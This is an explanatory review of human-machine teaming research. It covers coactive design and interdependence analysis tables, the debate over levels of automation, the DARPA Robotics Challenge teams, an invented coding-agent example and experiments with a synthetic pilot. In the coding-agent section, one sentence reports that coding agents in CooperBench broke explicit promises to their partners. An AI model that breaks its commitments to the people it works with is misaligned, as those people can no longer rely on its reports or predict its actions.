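Most robots have been built to work alone, and working jointly takes more than each party's individual skill. In Herbert Clark's comparison of a solo with a duet, two pianists may each be able to play a piece alone without a mistake. Playing the same music as a duet is a different process, because each has to follow the other and play in a way the other can follow. This extra work isn't due to a lack of ability, since both can already play the piece. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, add that either player's failure will spoil the performance, however well the other plays.

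An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Coactive Design: Why Interdependence Must Shape Autonomy*, turns this into a third measure of a machine, alongside self-sufficiency and self-directedness. This measure is how well the machine supports interdependence, both by helping others who depend on it and by handling its own dependence on them. The silent autopilot on the icy aircraft was highly self-sufficient but scored close to zero on both, and making it stronger would not have changed that.

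### Required and opportunistic relationships

Some relationships are required for the work to proceed. A robot that must enter a room with one door depends on that door. Two machines that share a tool have to take turns, and a machine that processes another's output has to wait for it.

Other relationships are opportunistic, meaning that the work could go ahead without them but goes better with them. If the room has two doors, the robot can use either, but it benefits if a colleague mentions that one is blocked. Johnson and colleagues give everyday remarks as examples: "I'm running late", "Watch your step", "It has started to rain". Offering to collect a colleague's prescription while passing the drug store is the same kind of help.

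Roboticists have mostly worked on required interdependence: they identify what the robot cannot do and arrange for a person to do it. Coactive design gives equal attention to opportunistic interdependence. Under the older approach, the design is finished once the robot can complete its task unaided, because no required relationships remain. In coactive design, the designer still has to consider whether a person could make the robot faster or more reliable, and whether the robot could do the same for the person.

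Johnson and colleagues say they have observed that opportunistic relationships often separate great teams from good ones. Their evidence for this is thin. In a pilot study, they had twelve people, in teams of two to eight, search nine simulated rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Players could see only the room they were in, but they could talk freely. Around 60 percent of the communication consisted of progress updates and reports of what was in the rooms, which the players could have managed without. When the required order became more complicated, this share rose, and progress updates came to dominate.

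No machines took part, and the researchers described the results as too early to be conclusive. People volunteered a great deal of optional information when talking was easy, and they volunteered more as their work became more interdependent. The researchers did not report whether the teams that talked more also did better.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues turn relationships into requirements using the three properties that Woods and Klein had already asked for. Coactive design applies all three in both directions and ties them to particular relationships.

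A robot that Terrence Fong built for his doctoral research in 2001 shows all three. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one. When it couldn't tell, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to its operator's handheld computer. If no answer came in time, it decided for itself, so the operator's help was opportunistic.

**Observability** means that a party makes the relevant parts of its status visible, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. Fong's operator, for example, had to be able to see the obstacle. Observability also requires the ability to notice and interpret what others show. A picture doesn't help an operator who isn't looking at the screen or can't make out the scale of the rocks. The machine has to observe the person too, and Johnson and Vera consider machines poor at this. They note that telephones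 became much more useful once the devices could detect their owner's position and heading.

**Predictability** means that others can rely on a party's future actions when they plan their own. The operator could turn to other work because the robot would ask before proceeding whenever it was unsure. Predictability can come from a prior agreement, from the parties' models of each other, or from something as simple as a screen element that people learn in training. The complementary ability is to take the other party's plans into account. An operator who tells a robot she will be busy for ten minutes gains nothing if the robot cannot delay its questions.

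**Directability** means that a party can influence what others do and be influenced by them. It covers orders, role assignments, suggestions and warnings. The operator's "yes" changed the robot's route only because Fong had written the navigation software to accept an outside judgment at that point. A machine can also direct a person, for instance by warning of a hazard, if the person can still change course.

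Johnson and colleagues summarize the principle as "one can only give if the others can take". Display designers therefore cannot add support for interdependence after the software is finished, because the software itself must have information to show and a way to accept corrections.

The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, illustrates this. The first model cleaned a room by driving until it bumped into something and then setting off in another direction. A later model, the 980, builds a map and plans a route. Johnson and Vera write that this gave the owner a map of which areas are clean, a notice when the job is done, an estimate of how long it will take, and control over the schedule. A machine that moves at random has no route to display and can't offer much of an estimate. The new algorithm was also more efficient, so the same change improved both taskwork and teamwork. A change won't always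 improve both, and this example doesn't show how a designer should choose between them.

Designers can also use the three properties to diagnose problems in a system already in use. Johnson and colleagues apply them to a 2007 field study by Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen, in which scientists worked with a rover in a desert. The scientists could not watch the rover carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They did not know why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over it in actions that only the rover could perform.

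Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide just enough of each property to support the relationships they have chosen, because surplus information can be as harmful as missing information. To find out how much is enough, they use a table that lists each step of the task and who could help whom with it.

### Four things to settle early

Johnson, with Vera of NASA, later arranged these ideas under four headings: state, structure, skills and strategy.

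- State is what the parties know about the situation, the machine, the people and the team as a whole.
- Structure is how the parts of the task and the roles in the team depend on one another.
- Skills are the means of coordinating, which for a machine are the three properties just described.
- Strategy is the judgment of when to use those means, such as when to interrupt someone.

Johnson and Vera want designers to work out the state and structure first, then use these to determine which skills the machine gets. Development teams usually start by building what the technology can do and let people adapt to whatever interaction results. The order matters because design choices limit everyone later. For example, if nobody built in a way to correct the machine's map, people can't add one during the job, however clever their strategy is.

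Under structure, the least familiar heading, Johnson and Vera borrow a classification of group tasks from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In an additive task, such as picking up litter, each member's work adds to the total, so if a robot stops, the team loses only that robot's share. In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. A platoon hasn't crossed a bridge until its last member is over, so a stalled robot holds up the whole group. A robot therefore needs to report the same fault far more urgently in a conjunctive task.

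Johnson and Vera's framework includes levels of automation under structure, as descriptions of a few ways to divide the work. Supporters of the levels intended a larger role for them.

### The exchange of 2018

Supporters of levels of automation made their case in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened the issue with an assessment of the framework, in which he set out the criticisms of it. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports three of them: designers should not use some of the levels at all, the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question.

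Kaber still wanted to keep levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, say his two reasons were convenience and the lack of any replacement. He accepted that experiments had produced conflicting results and hoped that finer-grained levels would predict better. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), a commentary that agreed with him, called for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and field research.

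Sheridan, by contrast, said in 2018 that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). He also thought the US road safety agency's categories for automated cars were a clear example of levels that did not suit their purpose. According to his textbook, he and Verplank had wanted the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

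This is a good defence of the 1978 scale, and making it means conceding the designers' complaint. It fits the later history less well, because *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered its scheme as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated". Engineers who looked to levels for guidance were using them as that paper proposed.

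In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Christopher Wickens (2017), the third of those authors, defended the idea as a prediction. He argued that a model of the trade-off in automation could address some of Kaber's doubts about using the idea in design. The trade-off is that as the machine does more, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people lose track of the situation and do worse when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

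Mica Endsley, another participant, had described the downside of the trade-off as the "automation conundrum". In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she writes that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Her 2017 paper *From Here to Autonomy* builds this into a model of how people oversee autonomous systems, in which the level of autonomy is only one of several design choices.

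Others in the exchange wanted to replace the levels. Johnson and his colleagues proposed coactive design as a way to decide what to automate. John Lee proposed analysing the network of people and machines around a piece of automation, since automation doesn't operate as a single independent element.

### Whether the predictions hold

Levels of autonomy can be defended as predictions only if the predictions are right. The strongest evidence for them was a 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of industrial plants, found that only four of the 18 had used anyone other than students. Those four had tested military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators to these four.

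The pattern largely disappeared. Routine performance had no relation to the degree of automation in three of the five studies, improved with it in one, and got worse in another. Neither of the two studies that measured workload found a relation, nor did three of the four that measured situation awareness. In the fourth, the nuclear study, awareness rose with more automation, contrary to Endsley's conundrum.

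Five studies is a small sample, and the method counts only statistically significant differences, so an experiment with few participants can show no relation where a modest one exists. Jamieson and Skraaning still had doubts about the ranking method. In 2020, after the special issue, they again reported weak evidence for the trade-off among professionals. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had low statistical power and measurement problems, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' accounts of their experience.

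Both sides can accept that the 2014 results support useful predictions for simple work environments, as Jamieson and Skraaning grant. Someone designing a simple monitoring task can therefore reasonably expect that a high level of automation will leave the operator with less to do and less knowledge of what is going on. Whether the same is true in a control room full of experts is an open question, and the experts' training and habits may matter more than the level of automation.

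Practitioners have been less patient with levels of automation than researchers have. According to a report for the US aviation regulator, several airlines told their pilots to use a fixed scale of automation levels. The airlines dropped this approach after some experience, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system in ways that don't fit a single scale. The new policies let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation. In oil drilling, an industry group spent five or six meetings on the concept, but when its speaker asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found it useful, nobody said yes.

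Kaber's best example of practical success was the car industry, which has adopted a six-level standard. The standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in how the car moves. Drivers also have trouble with such classifications. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that consumers are often confused about what their cars can do, and proposes just two categories, "driving" and "riding". These describe what the person has to do, which a ranking of the machine's autonomy leaves out.

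A designer who knows the level of autonomy can therefore predict that an operator taken out of a decision may lose some awareness, but not which display or control would restore it. With coactive design, the designer can identify the missing relationship but cannot estimate how much its loss will matter. Johnson and colleagues claimed "a great deal of predictive power" for interdependence. In their 2011 demonstration, they reasoned about an imaginary system and predicted which relationships a change would break, but they did not measure the effect on anyone's performance.

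Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed the teamwork approach as an alternative to the narrow choice of levels. In planning for highly automated nuclear plants, they wanted to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to it. Research on levels had not helped answer these questions. But they warned their colleagues against treating teamwork or trust as the single explanation, because a designer who considers only teamwork will overlook other solutions, as designers who considered only levels had done.

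## Interdependence analysis step by step

Interdependence analysis turns a description of a job into a list of what the machine and its interface must be able to do. The designer fills in a table, looks for ways people and machines could help one another, and chooses which to support. The table's first columns come from ordinary task analysis, in which an analyst breaks a job into steps and records what each one requires. Johnson and colleagues added columns for who could carry out each step and who could help with it.

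### The columns

The left-hand columns list the task and its subtasks. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires, one per row. Fetching a mug, for instance, requires a way to recognize the mug, a route to it and a hand that can grip it. These get separate rows because a colleague may be able to supply one but not the others. For example, a person at a screen can point out the right mug to a robot but can't grip it for the robot.

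The remaining columns are grouped by how the roles are assigned. The first column in each group is for the performer, who has the main responsibility for the subtask, and the others are for supporting team members. Each group has a different performer. With one person and one robot, there are two groups. In the first, the robot performs and the person supports, and in the second they switch roles. A designer who thinks of people only as backup for the robot would leave out the second group and miss the ways the robot could help the person.

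In each of these cells the designer enters a color, which has a different meaning for performers and supporters.

| Color | Performer | Supporting team member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Help could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute, but not enough to do it alone | Help is required |
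| Red | Cannot do it | Can give no help |

Johnson and colleagues give everyday examples for most of these. A robot that finds its way around an office unaided is a green performer, and one that sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug is yellow. A robot that can lift only 50 pounds is orange when the load is heavier, and one with no way to open a door is red. A robot that can work out the shortest route much faster than a person is a green supporter.

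A supporter's color describes what its help would add, not whether it could do the job itself. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (Zach, 2016), a US Marine captain's thesis that applied the method to military robots, gives the example of a robot searching a room. The robot can search unaided but will miss an object on top of a tall table, so it is a yellow performer. A person who could check the tabletop is a yellow supporter, even if they would take all day to search the room alone.

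### Reading the colors

The designer reads across each row, comparing the performer with the supporters. Johnson and colleagues suggest looking for three things:

- a performer who lacks some capacity, and a colleague who can provide it
- a performer who is not fully reliable, and a colleague who can make up for that
- capacities that overlap, so that one party could help another even though nobody needs help

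If the performer and the supporter are both orange, the relationship is required. Yellow or green in a supporter's column means the relationship is opportunistic. If the performer is red, somebody else has to take the lead.

A yellow performer whose supporters are all red deserves the most attention. The performer will sometimes fail and no one can help, so the arrangement has a single point of failure. The designer can make the performer more reliable, find another performer, or find out why nobody can help.

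Sometimes the reason is only a missing interface. An operator in another building can recognize a fire hose immediately, but only after someone has built a display for the robot's camera feed. The colors describe the system at one point in its development, and Johnson and colleagues expect the designer to revise them as the system changes.

### From colors to a working design

After choosing which relationships to support, the designer specifies what each one requires: observability (who must observe what), predictability (who must be able to predict what) and directability (who must be able to direct whom). For example, Fong's robot asked its operator about doubtful obstacles. In the table, robot and operator are both yellow for judging whether an obstacle is passable. To support that relationship, the operator needs a view of the obstacle, the operator's answer must be able to change the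 robot's route, and the robot must reliably ask before it drives on.

Fong's picture and yes-or-no question were only one way to meet these requirements. Johnson and colleagues call choosing a mechanism a creative process that will probably remain more art than science. Their main criterion is whether the mechanism is sufficient for the relationship. They also favour mechanisms that serve several relationships at once. A regular progress report, for example, can show one colleague how far the work has got and another that it is finished.

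After building a mechanism, the designer has to go back to the table and check whether the mechanism has disrupted other relationships or created new needs. If it has, the designer repeats the process. Ordinary performance tests and user tests follow.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer works with a coding agent on a program written in a language she doesn't know. They have to agree on a change, edit the code, test it and approve the result. Her company requires her to make the final decision without the agent's advice. At first the agent shows her only the finished code. The designers then consider two additions: a plan in plain words that the engineer can read and change before the agent edits anything, and flags on the edits the agent is unsure about. Where an addition changes a color, the table gives the old color, then the new one.

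| Subtask and required capacity | Engineer performs | Agent supports | Agent performs | Engineer supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree: settle what the change should do | Orange | Orange | Red | – |
| Edit: write correct code | Red | – | Yellow | Red, then yellow |
| Test: find out whether the program misbehaves | Yellow | Red, then yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Approve: take responsibility for the change | Green | Red | Red | – |

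Agreement needs both of them, since the engineer knows what she wants but can't know what the agent has understood until it restates the change. This gives one workable arrangement. Editing also has one, because only the agent can write the code and she cannot help. Either of them can run the tests, which gives two arrangements, and only she can approve. The number of ways through the whole task is the product of these:

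1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 2

The plan adds a second arrangement for editing. The agent can still edit alone, but it can also follow a plan that the engineer has corrected. The flags add a third arrangement for testing, in which the engineer tests the program herself and concentrates on what the flagged edits affect.

1 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 6

Multiplying assumes that the choices are independent, meaning that any way of editing can precede any way of testing. If the agent could flag an edit only by comparing it with a plan the engineer had corrected, it could not flag edits it made alone. There would then be two ways to test after the agent edited alone and three after it followed her plan, for a total of five routes.

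More routes make the work more resilient because people can try another when one fails. How much this helps depends on why the first one failed. If the agent gets one edit in five wrong, whether it works alone or follows a corrected plan, and the failures are unrelated, a second attempt leaves only one edit in 25 wrong, provided testing catches the first failure. But if both attempts fail because the engineer and the agent misunderstood each other at the start, one in five will still be wrong. All six routes depend on the same agreement and the same approval, and the two additions have not improved either.

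The additions also create new requirements. The engineer has to see the plan early enough to change it, her changes have to alter the edits, and the agent has to follow the plan or stop and tell her. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, given that the coding agents in CooperBench broke explicit promises to their partners. When the designers re-check the table, they should also ask how the flags affect testing. An engineer who has learned to look at flagged edits may check the others less carefully and miss errors the agent was confident about. Somebody also has to build and maintain the additions, and the engineer has to learn when each route is worth using.

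### The simulated robot of 2013

The main field test was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition to develop robots that could help after disasters. Johnson and Bradshaw were on the team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which based its whole system on coactive design.

The first phase took place in simulation in 2013. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified from 126 entries. Each operated a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross mud, hills and debris; get into a car, drive it along a road with obstacles and get out; and pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Teams did five versions of each of these three tasks. They had 30 minutes for each attempt and didn't know the details in advance.

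DARPA limited the bandwidth in order to encourage autonomous solutions. IHMC decided to accept a penalty for using more of it and have the operator and the robot work together. Johnson and colleagues show what this meant for picking up the hose:

| Part of the job | What the analysis showed | What the team built |
|---|---|---|
| Taking steps | The operator could hardly help with balance, because of the delay | Walking software, on which the team spent much of its effort |
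| Recognizing the hose | Easy for the operator; the robot had no means of doing it | A virtual hose that the operator placed in a 3D model of the scene |
| Positioning the hand | Either could do it, but neither reliably | A virtual arm that the operator could drag into position |
| Checking the grasp | The robot could not do it, and its hand hid the hose from view | A second view of the 3D model, which the operator could turn to any angle |

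The virtual hose gave the robot a position to walk to and plan its steps around. If the robot misjudged its own position, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one in the picture, and the operator saw the error and dragged the virtual hose back. Operators made 34 such corrections in the five hose runs. Before the real arm moved, the virtual arm showed the position it would take, and turned from green to red if the real arm couldn't reach it.

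The team learned most from a piece of automation that failed. To save work, the team recorded a successful grasp and lift as a script that the robot could replay. This removed the operator's chance to check the grasp, which the robot could not check itself. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script with a preview of each action. But the robot still did not always position its hand correctly, and when it didn't, the operator could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could alter, repeat or skip any step. A designer could have predicted both problems from the table, which showed that the robot could not verify its grasp and rated it yellow for positioning its hand.

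The operators used that freedom constantly. They ran about ten scripts in each hose run, and only half of the scripts finished without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered every time by retrying or using another method.

The rarely used routes were also worth having. Operators gave 99 percent of their arm commands through the virtual arm. The remaining one percent went to individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues report that without this option the team would have failed three of the five hose runs. In one driving run, the car left the road, and the jolt moved the robot out of position for its automatic method of shifting into reverse. The operator saw what was wrong and engaged reverse another way.

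IHMC finished first with 52 of 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 34. The bandwidth penalty was small, as IHMC scored 95 on the organizers' measure of bandwidth saved, compared with 99 for the best of the nine leading teams.

Because every team used the same simulated robot, this is the cleanest comparison in the competition, but the teams still differed in skill, experience and walking software as well as in design method. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, fewer than those of most leading teams, so good walking must account for some of its success. WPI's robot fell just as often, but the team scored 13 points fewer. Johnson and colleagues attribute their result to resilience, which fits WPI's lower score, but they concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same mechanisms without coactive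 design.

They also credit the method with saving time. The teams had nine months to prepare, and IHMC spent none of it on software to recognize the hose or to avoid obstacles while walking, because the operator could do both. The method's most practical benefit may be that it gives engineers a reason to leave features out.

### The Trials and the Finals

Later in 2013 the teams moved to real robots for the Trials, which had eight tasks. Johnson (2015) reports that IHMC came second with an Atlas robot built by Boston Dynamics. The winner, Schaft, had a different robot that could walk with its knees pointing backwards, which made the ladder task much easier than it was for Atlas. We can therefore learn little from the result about how the two teams designed for teamwork, although IHMC finished ahead of every other team that used Atlas.

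*DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* (Inside Autonomous Vehicles) describes the 2015 Finals, in which 23 teams had one hour to have their robots drive a car and get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, plug in a cord, cross rubble and climb stairs. Only three teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST of South Korea won with a robot that combined legs and wheels. IHMC also completed all eight, since by Zach's account it had the same score as KAIST and came second on time. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team placed first or second in all three phases.

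IHMC's main operator, John Carff, thought the virtual arm gave his team an advantage. He said in Studeri's *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* that some other teams could only tell the robot where to move. He could preview the arm's path and check that it would not hit anything. The robot could also suggest a move for the operators to verify.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* gives a more mixed account. Atkeson, whose rival team from WPI and Carnegie Mellon University also used an Atlas, worked with Babu and colleagues to collect reports from many of the teams and review the videos. They found that the leading Atlas teams had used surprisingly similar approaches. Operators pointed out objects in images, the robot planned its steps and kept its balance, and the operator could correct the steps. No robot in the Finals was fully autonomous or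 fully under remote control.

Other teams arrived at much the same division of work without using the table. This weakens the case for the table as a method but supports the idea behind it. Across the teams, operators wanted to control the robot at several levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them.

The Atlas teams rank differently if reliability counts for more than the best score. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, the WPI-CMU team earned 14 of 16 possible points over the two days. It was the only team that attempted every task without its robot falling or needing physical rescue. The team had told its operators not to rush, and its first run ended about 30 seconds before the time limit. IHMC's robot fell on the stairs on the first day, partly because of a software bug that extensive testing had missed.

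WPI-CMU was reliable partly because its robot and operator worked well together. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot when it seemed about to push itself over. This gave the operator time to step in, and Atkeson and colleagues credit it with preventing several falls. An interdependence table would show the robot as a yellow performer at keeping its balance and the operator as a yellow supporter. IHMC had marked the operator as little help with balance because of the delay, which was reasonable for a robot in mid-stride. But half a second of delay matters much less once a robot has stopped, so the right color depended on whether the robot could freeze itself, which IHMC's analysts had not considered.

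Atkeson and colleagues concluded that operators were the source of both the robots' good performance and many failures. Each of the top six teams, including IHMC, had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. To address this, the researchers proposed reducing the information on the screen and the number of options. They suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

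This goes against the advice to provide more routes, but the WPI-CMU team's own robot also shows the problem with having too few. The team missed two points, both on the drilling task, and one of them because an arm failed. The robot's two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time, and the team came to see its two-handed drilling strategies as a big mistake. IHMC's arm controls suggest a compromise. An interface can present one method that works nearly all the time and hide the alternatives until the operator needs them. Operators would still have to practise the alternatives, though, and those on the WPI-CMU team made errors after months of practice with what they had.

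### Drawing the routes

By the Finals, IHMC had extended the table to show how a team could complete a whole task. Zach reproduces an example in which the left half is the usual analysis and the right half shows which component, human or machine, could do each piece of work and what it would need. The designer can then trace lines from one row to the next, and each unbroken line is a workable route. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint Activity* includes a table of this kind for the task of crossing rough terrain.

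The drawing shows how the routes connect, which a count of them would miss. If all the lines pass through a single cell, as they do at the engineer's approval, losing that cell stops the work, however many routes there are elsewhere. A designer can also see which routes are unconnected and so cannot replace each other once the work is under way.

### Marines with two robots

Zach tested whether the method could handle a larger team. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory was developing Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC), a system of air and ground robots meant to scout for small units. Zach reduced the team to one Marine, one air robot and one ground robot. He organized the table by the steps Marines already follow when they plan a mission, from receiving the order to supervising the work.

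In IHMC's table the person and the robot took turns as performer, so each capacity had four cells. With three parties, each capacity has nine cells, in three groups of three columns. To keep this manageable, Zach added gray for roles that do not apply. For example, only the air robot can resolve a conflict over its airspace, and the ground robot cannot help. Seven of the nine cells are therefore gray, which leaves one relationship to examine, between the air robot and the Marine.

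Before a mission, the Marine marks the area to be scanned on a tablet. Moving the boundary by a few millimetres, which looks trivial to her, might commit the robot to three more hours, two extra passes and a stop to refuel. Zach therefore wanted the map to show the scanning time as she moves the boundary, which is a requirement for predictability. More generally, he found from the analysis that the Marine had to tell the machines which areas mattered and which to scan first, and that the machines had to report what they and their sensors could do and how long it would take.

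The project team used the tables to choose a few requirements for a demonstration in 2016. Zach recommended the method for the rest of the programme because it had helped the team decide where to spend limited time and money. He did not compare it with another method or measure whether Marines performed better with the resulting design. He was also not an outside judge of the method, because he had learned it at IHMC from Matthew Johnson and returned there to check that he was applying it correctly.

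### Where the method is weak

Zach's tables also show how quickly the analysis grows. If every team member takes a turn as performer, the number of cells for each capacity is the square of the number of members, so a squad of four Marines with two robots would need 36. Zach had to divide his tables into 24 parts for one kind of reconnaissance mission with three team members. The number of routes grows even faster. Ten subtasks with two arrangements each give 1,024 routes, far more than anyone could test. Gray cells help, and a designer can limit the full analysis to the subtasks where failure would have serious consequences, but must judge which those are before doing the analysis.

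The colors depend on judgment too. Zach drew heavily on his experience as an infantry officer, and another analyst might have colored the same cells differently. Johnson and colleagues do not report whether independent analysts would agree. The categories are also coarse. A robot that fails once in ten thousand attempts and one that fails every third time are both yellow, although only the second needs constant help. Where tests have measured failure rates, a designer can write them into the cells, and probably should for anything dangerous.

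For systems built on language models, the colors may also go out of date. A robot arm can lift about as much next year as it can this year, but a supplier can replace the model inside a coding agent in an afternoon. The new model may be better at editing but worse at flagging uncertain edits, which would make it dangerous for the engineer to keep checking only the flagged ones. After each update, teams would therefore need to retest at least the yellow cells and any green cell that nobody is watching. Most teams won't do that much work by hand, but they could at least use the table to see which relationships to test again.

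Most of all, the method lacks a controlled comparison in which several teams of similar skill design for the same machine and job, some with the table and some with ordinary task analysis. The competition results show that designers who used interdependence analysis could build an excellent system under severe time pressure, but not how much of that success came from the table and how much from the people who filled it in.

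## How machine teammates have performed in experiments

The DARPA Robotics Challenge compared whole systems from rival engineering groups that differed in many ways, but an experimenter can give every team the same job and displays and change only who fills one role. Nancy Cooke's group in Arizona did this with crews operating a simulated unmanned aircraft. The pilot was a person in some crews and a computer model in others.

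### Three roles and one aircraft

The crew has three members, who communicate by text message. On each mission they have 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 targets.

- The navigator plans the route and announces the speed and altitude limits for each target.
- The pilot controls the aircraft's heading, altitude and airspeed.
- The photographer sets the camera and needs the aircraft to be at a suitable height and speed.

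Nobody can take a good photograph alone, and the messages have to come in a certain order. The navigator gives the pilot the details of the next target. The pilot and the photographer settle on an altitude and airspeed, and the photographer then tells the others whether the picture is good. In one of the group's earlier experiments, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open text messages, and performance rose as this delay fell.

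Cooke's theory of "interactive team cognition" holds that a team's thinking consists more of the interaction among its members than of what each one knows. Her group therefore measures who tells whom what, and when. The theory predicts that a skilled pilot who interacts badly with the rest of the crew will lower the whole crew's performance.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the synthetic pilot used in its experiments. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot in ACT-R, a software framework that imitates human memory, vision and movement. It had 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, which made it one of the largest cognitive models ever built. One component read messages, another composed replies and managed the conversation, a third flew the aircraft, and a fourth kept track of the situation for the other three. The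 developers designed it to work as part of a team, guided by studies of human crews.

In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the machine pilot scored 889 points, while the novice human pilots in the later experiment averaged about 765. Cooke and colleagues nevertheless predicted that it would succeed more on its own than as a team player. They expected it to time its messages badly, give its partners little backup and fail to adapt to differences between them.

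Before the experiment began, the model could not handle the range of messages people typed, so the researchers gave participants specific instructions and message templates for talking to the pilot. They could have spent more time improving the model's comprehension, but they wanted to move on to deeper questions about teamwork.

### The results from 30 teams

In the main experiment, 30 teams each flew five missions in a single seven-hour session. Ten teams had the synthetic pilot and ten had a novice human pilot. In the remaining ten, an experimenter who knew the task flew the aircraft and followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right moments. The 70 participants were students at Arizona State University. During the missions, the researchers introduced "roadblocks", such as an unplanned target, to see whether the team would notice and respond.

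Each team began a mission with 1,000 points and lost some for missed targets, slow photography and time spent with a warning or alarm showing. The pilot had a separate score on the same scale, with deductions for alarms, warnings and flying off the planned route. After each target, two experimenters rated how well the team had coordinated.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
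|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Coordination rating (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The journal article *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports the main finding that teams with the synthetic pilot did as well as novice human teams over a whole mission, but took longer to deal with each target. "As well as" is a little generous, because the difference was just not statistically significant. With only ten teams of each kind, the reported significance level implies that the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 20 points in favour of the novices to 110 points in favour of the synthetic teams.

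The synthetic pilot's own score is harder to dispute. It was much lower than the novices' scores and far lower than the pilot had achieved with software partners. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novices', so the average of 608 probably combines some good missions with some very bad ones. In four missions the model stopped interacting with its human partners, even when they sent it clear and timely messages. Cooke and colleagues treated the team scores from those missions as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for studying coordination, but it makes the machine look better than it was, since a real crew would face the consequences if its pilot stopped answering.

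Oddly, a weaker pilot did not lower the team's score. The human members may have made up for its failings, as Klein and colleagues expected people to do with a limited partner, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

Over the day, teams with the experimenter improved, teams with the synthetic pilot scored lower in the fifth mission than in the first, and teams with novice pilots showed no significant change. These trends are somewhat tentative, because the overall test for a difference between them was not significant. The trends in the pilots' own scores did differ significantly, with novice pilots improving with practice and the synthetic pilot getting worse.

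### Why a pilot that could communicate did not coordinate

Cooke and colleagues distinguish pushing information, as when a pilot tells the photographer "I am at 2500 feet now," from pulling it, as when the photographer has to ask for the altitude. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human teams, members sent more unprompted updates as they gained experience and asked somewhat fewer questions. An unprompted update saves a message and a wait, but the sender has to know what the other person will need next. That requires an adequate model of the other participants, which was the second of the ten challenges published in 2004.

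The synthetic pilot lacked such a model. According to the National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the pilot communicated successfully in restricted language but did not anticipate what its human partners needed to know. They had to ask, and the team fell behind on its targets while they waited for an answer.

The committee also reports that the human members "entrained" on the synthetic pilot, meaning that they fell into its pattern of behaviour, and coordination eventually broke down across the team. This is more surprising, because nothing prevented the navigator and photographer from keeping each other informed. A plausible explanation is that people who get no information from one teammate stop volunteering it to the others as well.

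The evidence that the synthetic pilot failed to anticipate its teammates' needs is stronger than the evidence that its teammates' behavior drifted. Teams with the synthetic pilot exchanged the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often, as one would expect if the pilot answered late and volunteered little. But the low number of updates doesn't show that the other two members changed their behavior, because a team's total falls when even one member says little.

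The questions are also harder to interpret than the updates. Cooke and colleagues report that these teams requested information more than they volunteered it, and that their questions about other members' status did not decline over the day. However, these teams averaged only 5.5 such questions in the first mission, compared with 14.2 for the novice teams and 17.9 for the teams with the experimenter, so the number had much less room to fall. The researchers left a closer analysis of message timing for later.

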